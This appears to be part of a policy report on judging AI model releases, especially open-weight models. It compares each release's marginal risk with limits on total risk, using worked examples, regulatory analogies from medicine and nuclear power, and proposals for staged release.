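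GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the new reports and argues that being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place commitments a company will not follow. It warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's disclosures would make such reasoning easier to criticise, but Anthropic still writes the assessment and decides whether the benefits justify the risk.

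### Whether companies can make the comparison reliably

A company can easily overestimate the abilities of a competitor's model or underestimate its safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and that companies keep some safeguards secret. Companies also struggle to assess their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was unsure whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protection, and applied that protection as a precaution.

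Comparisons with open models are more reliable than comparisons with closed ones. Anyone can test an open model's weights, and can usually assume that a determined person could remove its safeguards. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how well people can use the model and whether they would switch to it. A closed rival could be much better protected than it appears, so a company that lowered its own safeguards to the rival's apparent level could become the easiest source of help.

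The provider of a closed model can at least correct such a mistake by restoring the stronger safeguards, which a developer that has published weights cannot do.

### What the European code allows

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a guide to meeting legal duties under the AI Act. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let companies consider open models when deciding how to secure their own against threats such as the theft of weights. A thief gains little from stealing a model that is no better than one anyone can download, so strict protection for it would prevent little harm.

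The code is less clear about safety measures, such as those that stop a model from helping its users do harm. The argument about theft does not apply well to these measures. Someone capable of stealing weights could almost certainly run an open model instead, but many ordinary chatbot customers would not. If the provider removed its safeguards because an open model had none, it would give dangerous help to people who might never have looked for an open model.

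European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they use the comparison as a minimum standard. Under a principle Williams and colleagues describe, a new system must be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had more fatal crashes.

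## Judging a model by its absolute capability

A rule that compares each new model with those already available can approve every release in a series whose combined effect is dangerous. Each developer shows, perhaps correctly, that its model adds very little, but the additions accumulate, and nobody decides whether the total is acceptable. Critics of such comparisons want developers to assess a model's absolute capability, meaning what it lets a person do regardless of what else is available, and the total risk people face once it is public.

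### How small additions build up

Suppose ten open-weight models come out one after another, and each raises the yearly chance of some disaster by 0.2 percentage points. A rule forbids any release that raises the chance by more than 0.5 points. Whether a model passes depends on what its developer compares it with.

| Release | Added by this model | Added by all models so far | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the time before the first |
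|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | Passes | Passes |
| 2nd | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | Passes | Passes |
| 3rd | 0.2 points | 0.6 points | Passes | Fails |
| 10th | 0.2 points | 2.0 points | Passes | Fails |

If developers compare each model with the one before it, all ten pass and the yearly chance of a disaster ends up 2 percentage points higher. Over the following ten years, that extra risk gives an 18% chance of at least one disaster. If the releases had stopped after the second model, the chance would be about 4%.

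From April to August 2026, a new model became the strongest open model for cyber work every 42 days on average. At that pace, ten such releases would take about 14 months.

Developers can also pass the first comparison by taking smaller steps. A single model that added all 2 points would fail, but the same increase would pass if spread over four or more releases. Increases also add up across developers. If ten companies each add 0.1 points a month, the risk grows by one point a month, while each company reports a tenth of that. A limit on the total increase per year would remove the advantage of small steps, but it would only slow the growth. At 0.5 points a year, the risk would still be 2 points higher after four years.

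Small steps are also easy to miss. If the best available test cannot reliably detect an increase of less than 0.5 points, testers who compare each model with its predecessor will find no clear difference ten times in a row. If they instead compare the third model with the baseline before the first, the difference is 0.6 points, which is above that threshold.

Some real releases have been large steps. On ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test, the best open score rose from 24% to 32% with Kimi K3 and then to 54% with GLM-5.3. A hypothetical rule permitting gains of up to 10 points over the best open model would have allowed Kimi K3 but blocked GLM-5.3. A hypothetical fixed limit of 30% would have blocked both. These scores measure capability, and nobody has shown that the chance of a disaster rose in proportion.

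### Fixed and moving baselines

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga call a fixed baseline, such as 2023 technology, "pre-AI" and a moving one "post-AI". They warn that if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each model may look safe because it adds little risk, while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

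Comparing risk with a pre-AI baseline shows how much AI has added but leaves out the danger that already existed. If the yearly chance of the disaster was 1% before modern AI, the first two releases in the example add 0.4 percentage points, bringing the total risk people face to 1.4%.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, described the same build-up in a June 2025 report and called it "risk creep". It also said that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues distinguish this sudden collapse of standards from a slow, unnoticed rise in risk. A regulator would have a fair chance of spotting the collapse, because several companies would weaken their safeguards soon after a rival's release. The slow rise is harder to catch because each decision looks reasonable on its own.

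Scientific advisers have become more cautious about judging models against a moving baseline. In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. In the second report, thirteen months later, Bengio and colleagues still presented this as one approach, but warned that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one. At least one company has moved the other way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that Google DeepMind's latest framework formally allows comparisons with competitors to justify deployment, and lists this among the changes that weakened the framework.

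*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise undetected across the whole industry. Like most warnings on the subject, this is an argument about what could happen. Medical regulators have dealt with moving baselines for much longer, and the drift in their field is documented.

### How comparisons drifted in medicine

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can often avoid the strictest form of approval by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, so these comparisons can form a chain. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one such chain. In 1995 regulators cleared a kit that tested for illegal drugs. In 2005 they cleared software that helped diagnose autoimmune diseases because they judged it equivalent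 to the drug test. In 2008 they cleared a test that identifies where in the body a cancer began, with the autoimmune software as its predicate. All three used a computer program to compare a sample with a database but otherwise had little in common.

The chain shows how far a series of comparisons can drift in 13 years, but not that the cancer test was unsafe. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, argues that small changes have little potential to harm the public and that makers need them to improve their products. But over time, these changes have let entirely new devices reach patients without the stricter review. Because the large change is made up of small, useful ones, regulators may find it difficult to prevent without discouraging innovation. The study mentions calls for a public database of the predicate device each maker used,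 which would help regulators find the points where a new device differs most from the closest earlier device. AI developers could easily publish the same kind of record by naming the model they compared each release with.

Drug trials can drift in a similar way. A company may show only that its new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If trials allow a 10% loss each time and each drug is 10% less effective than the last, the fifth replacement has 59% (0.9^5) of the original benefit. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the acceptable loss at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials.

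In AI studies, the closest equivalent to a placebo group is a group of people who attempt a task without a model. In the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, this group could use only the internet. Such groups are becoming harder to arrange because search engines now show AI-written answers and many participants will already have learned something from a chatbot. Recording how people perform without AI now would give researchers a fixed baseline to use in 2030.

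### Whether other people's recklessness is an excuse

There is also a moral objection to comparing risks with those that others create. Suppose a laboratory handles viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and then learns that another laboratory is just as careless. Few people would accept this as a reason to carry on. The second laboratory nearly doubles the chance of a pandemic starting within a year, from 11% to 21%.

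The example fits accidents better than deliberate misuse, where a second model may mostly attract people who already had the first. Biologists do sometimes judge a risk by how much it adds to existing ones. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may think one more adds fairly little risk, while they are more likely to object to work on a new pathogen. But strict regulation of biological research prevents laboratories from lowering their standards together, and most AI developers have no comparable minimum standard.

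Even for misuse, a model may add little risk because a disaster is already likely. Suppose that each of three similar models would independently create a 50% chance of a disaster. The first model makes the chance 50%, the second raises it to 75%, and the third raises it to 87.5%. The third developer can correctly report that its model adds only 12.5 points, one-seventh of the total. If the same criminals would instead use whichever model they could get, and would have the same outcome with any of them, the second and third models would add nothing, but the chance of disaster would still be 50%.

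Some developers would answer that they never relied on this comparison. They build powerful models because they expect their own involvement to improve the outcome, for example through safety research. They may be right, but a low marginal risk is not evidence of that benefit.

Comparing a model with its rivals also treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, though the best outcome may be for all developers to hold back. How hard this is to arrange depends on what each developer stands to gain. In game theory's stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, so they mainly need to trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by breaking an agreement whatever the others do, so the agreement needs penalties. Developers who believed that the next release might kill them too would be in something like a stag hunt. Fraud and sexual images are closer to a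 prisoner's dilemma, because they harm other people while the developer keeps the benefits of releasing the model. Voluntary restraint is therefore least likely to work for the harms that people already do with open models.

### Whether anyone can estimate absolute risk

Absolute risk is hard to estimate because, as Williams and colleagues explain, catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little evidence to work from. Telling whether one model is more dangerous than another is often much easier. Testers can find that a model completes 10% more harmful tasks than its predecessor without knowing how many people want to misuse either.

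However, such a figure does not show whether the increase matters. If the risk also rises by 10%, that adds 0.001 percentage points to a yearly chance of 0.01%, but half a point to a yearly chance of 5%. Estimating that one model adds 0.2 points is the difficult step, and adding up ten such estimates takes no further knowledge. If each estimate is typically off by 0.1 points, the total of 2 points will typically be off by about 0.3 points when the errors are independent, and by 1 point when every developer makes the same error.

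Researchers are developing ways to estimate the total risk. Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert reviewers, and then estimate how much the models change each step. Together, these estimates give the total risk and the amount that AI adds.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose estimating risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each has a probability that depends on the causes leading to it. For phishing, the causes might include how convincing the messages are, how many criminals send them, how well filters work and how often people fall for the messages that get through. When a better filter or a more persuasive model comes out, analysts can change one probability and recalculate the overall risk. They argue that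 limits on risk should be numerical even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when they are getting close to them. Phishing is easier to model than most threats because it happens every day and leaves plenty of data. A similar diagram for a deliberate epidemic would depend much more on guesses.

According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, American nuclear regulators set a benchmark of less than one case of serious damage to a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation, despite disagreement over the risk estimates. Other experts disputed the figures in an early risk study, but the study also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the major failures regulators had worried about. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island developed from such minor events. Reactors are easier to analyse than criminals, though, because engineers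 can measure how often a part fails, while criminals change their behaviour to defeat safety measures.

The nuclear benchmark limits the risk from each reactor but not the total risk. A hundred reactors that each just met the benchmark would together have about a 1% chance of core damage every year. If AI developers adopted a fixed limit for each model, total risk would likewise grow with the number of models, at least where people use them for different harms or where accidents add up.

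*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that estimates may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Suppose the true figure for each release in the example could be anywhere from a third of 0.2 points to three times as much. A cautious developer who used the top of the range would withhold even the first model, because it might add 0.6 points. One who used the bottom would publish seven models before reaching the limit. A delayed model can still be published later, but published weights can't be taken back, so there is good reason to choose a figure from the upper part of the range. That doesn't settle how far up to go, and delay has drawbacks for defenders and other lawful users.

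### Limits on capability instead of risk

Many companies avoid the problem by setting capability thresholds. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber abilities if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected real systems without human help. Testers can check for this fairly directly, and the result does not depend on what rivals have released. A series of small improvements will eventually reach such a threshold.

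Jackson and colleagues find that many existing thresholds rely only on capability tests or a few narrow scenarios, and are weakly linked to evidence of actual harm. A capability limit can also be right when a company sets it and wrong two years later. For example, the ability to exploit old software flaws becomes less dangerous once most computers install patches automatically, while the ability to design a virus becomes more dangerous once laboratory equipment gets cheaper. Some thresholds are not absolute either, because they measure how much a model helps beyond existing tools. If those tools include the latest open models, the threshold rises with every release.

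A limit on total risk can take account of such changes. In the earlier example, suppose that better defences remove 0.1 points of risk between one release and the next. The increase after n releases is then:

0.2 × n − 0.1 × (n − 1) = 0.1 × n + 0.1

The fourth release brings the increase to exactly 0.5 points and the fifth exceeds the limit, so developers could publish four models instead of two. If defences removed 0.2 points each time, the increase would never exceed 0.2 points, and the limit would not block any of the ten releases.

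The simplest approach is probably to set a limit on risk, translate it into capabilities that testers can check, and redo the translation as defences and equipment change. The risk limit stays fixed, so the capability limit can change for those reasons but not merely because rivals have released stronger models.

### When a limit blocks a release that changes little

A fixed limit can stop a developer from publishing a model even when misusers would use an equally capable one instead. This is a valid objection to fixed limits, but the limit also does less harm in that situation than it seems to. An open model that is a perfect substitute for criminals is probably a good substitute for most lawful users too. Some of them would still lose something, such as those who need a more efficient model, different licence terms or a developer in a country they trust. The objection is strongest where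 lawful users have such needs and misusers do not.

The limit also favors developers who publish first. In the example, the first two developers publish and the third cannot, although its model adds no more risk than theirs did. This gives every company a reason to publish early, perhaps before it has finished testing. A government could reserve part of the limit for later models, or judge models by their benefits instead of by which came first. Either method would require the government to choose among companies, and a company has no authority to make that choice for its competitors.

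The Frontier Model Forum also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, which makes it harder to set a limit. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment added 0.4 points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. A limit of 0.5 points on the total increase would then rule out any AI model that added 0.2, while a limit that used a pre-AI baseline and counted only AI's contribution would still allow two such models. Developers could fairly complain about the stricter limit, since they did not cause the change. But a model that helps people use laboratory equipment becomes more dangerous when the equipment gets cheaper, so ignoring the change would understate the model's danger.

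### When others carry on

If the developer of the third model withholds it and a rival publishes an equally capable one five months later, the risk still exceeds the limit. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a strict standard could handicap the company that follows it, and that companies may be unable to maintain one without industry-wide or international rules.

The five months could still be valuable because they allow more time to prepare. If a company holds back its model, rivals also can't use that model as a baseline to justify releasing their own. How much this matters depends on whether the rivals would have waited for such a justification. A developer that has promised to compare its models with those already public might wait, but one with no safety policy would not.

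If companies agreed not to publish open-weight models, participants could easily detect a violation because a release is public. Secret training is much harder to detect. However, a single violation is permanent, whereas countries that agree to limit fishing can recover from a bad year.

A fixed limit can still be useful when only some developers follow it, but it cannot guarantee that the risk will stay below the limit, even though it appears to. A company can honestly say that its own releases will not take the risk above 0.5 points, but only governments acting together could come close to promising that the risk will stay below that level.

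### What one developer changes and what a society accepts

Much of the disagreement arises because the two standards have different purposes. Comparing a model with existing ones estimates what changes if one developer publishes it, while a limit on absolute risk sets how much danger a society is willing to accept, whoever causes it. A release can therefore meet one standard and fail the other.

| | The model adds little risk | The model adds a lot of risk |
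|---|---|---|
| Total risk stays under the limit | Publishing is reasonable | A delay could give defenders time to prepare |
| Total risk is over the limit | Withholding this model alone prevents little, so the remedy has to cover other developers or improve defences | Withholding it prevents serious harm |

Most of the dispute concerns the lower left case, where the model adds little to a risk that is already high. Supporters of comparisons argue that blocking the model would not make anyone much safer, critics argue that the situation is unacceptable, and both can be right. It would be a mistake to conclude from the small addition that the total risk is acceptable, or to expect one company's refusal to release a model to lower that total.

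Once the total risk from public models exceeds the limit, it is also hard to bring back down. A regulator can shut down a nuclear reactor, but the risk from open weights falls only if defences improve or fewer people attempt harm. A society that wants to stay under a limit therefore has to act before reaching it.

### Rules that combine a limit with a comparison

Several proposals use both standards. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) concerns organisations that accept a small loss of performance each time they replace a model. It names three ways to control the accumulated loss: compare every release with the same fixed reference, keep a running budget of tolerated losses, or set a target for the whole sequence. Its experiments cover only a single upgrade. In the example, a running budget of 0.5 points would have 0.1 left after two releases.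 The third developer would have to halve the risk its model adds, or wait until better defences restored part of the budget.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that each company could promise to keep its safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current level, and share enough information for others to do the same. This would make a race to the bottom less likely. It would not prevent a gradual build-up, because the industry's current level changes over time, and ten companies with equally strict standards could still each add 0.2 points.

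*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that AI safeguards tighten when capabilities surge across the industry and relax when progress slows. The idea is based on banking rules introduced since the 2008 financial crisis, which make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. Before the crisis, regulators mainly checked whether each bank was sound and paid less attention to risks that many banks were taking at once. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, with public releases as a possible later step. For open weights, the extra protection would have to come before publication, perhaps as longer testing or a longer delay. A rule that responds to the speed of progress would miss a slow build-up, so it would also need a limit on total capability.

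The framework by Tse and colleagues comes closest to combining all of these approaches for open models. It compares a model with others and also sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning. Developers can publish a model in full only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even with its safeguards removed. Models with a higher but tolerable risk get a restricted or gradual release, and developers suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line. Developers should also retest after material changes to a model's training, tools or release method, and periodically review whether the combined effect of past releases calls for a different threshold.

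The last requirement addresses the build-up directly, but Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and set no limit on the total. A developer who wanted to publish could conclude at every review that the threshold was still suitable. An outside body that reviewed all developers' models together would be harder to persuade, and would also see additions that no single company can see.

Even with a fixed limit, repeated testing makes it more likely that a model over the limit will pass. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model that is slightly too dangerous. If developers submit ten such models and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) demonstrates the same effect for AI systems that analyse data and keep changing. The risk accumulates even when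 each check has an error rate of only 0.5%, so the paper caps the chance of ever approving a bad version and makes the checks stricter to stay under that cap. This risk matters for open weights because a single mistaken approval is enough to release a dangerous model that can't be recalled.

A staged release gives developers a chance to find such mistakes while they can still correct them. The second *International AI Safety Report* describes this as giving access to progressively larger groups. In the example, the third developer could first offer its model through a monitored service. If the safeguards stopped 80% of the harm, the model would add 0.04 points instead of 0.2, and the total increase would be 0.44, under the limit. The developer could then publish the weights once defences had removed at least 0.1 points of the existing risk.

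The conditions for moving to the next stage matter more than the number of stages. Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. A developer could instead wait until software makers had fixed the serious flaws its model found and most users had installed the patches. That might take months, and a rival might publish an equal model in the meantime. The developer would then have to recalculate both the risk its own model adds, which would now be lower, and the total risk, which would be higher.
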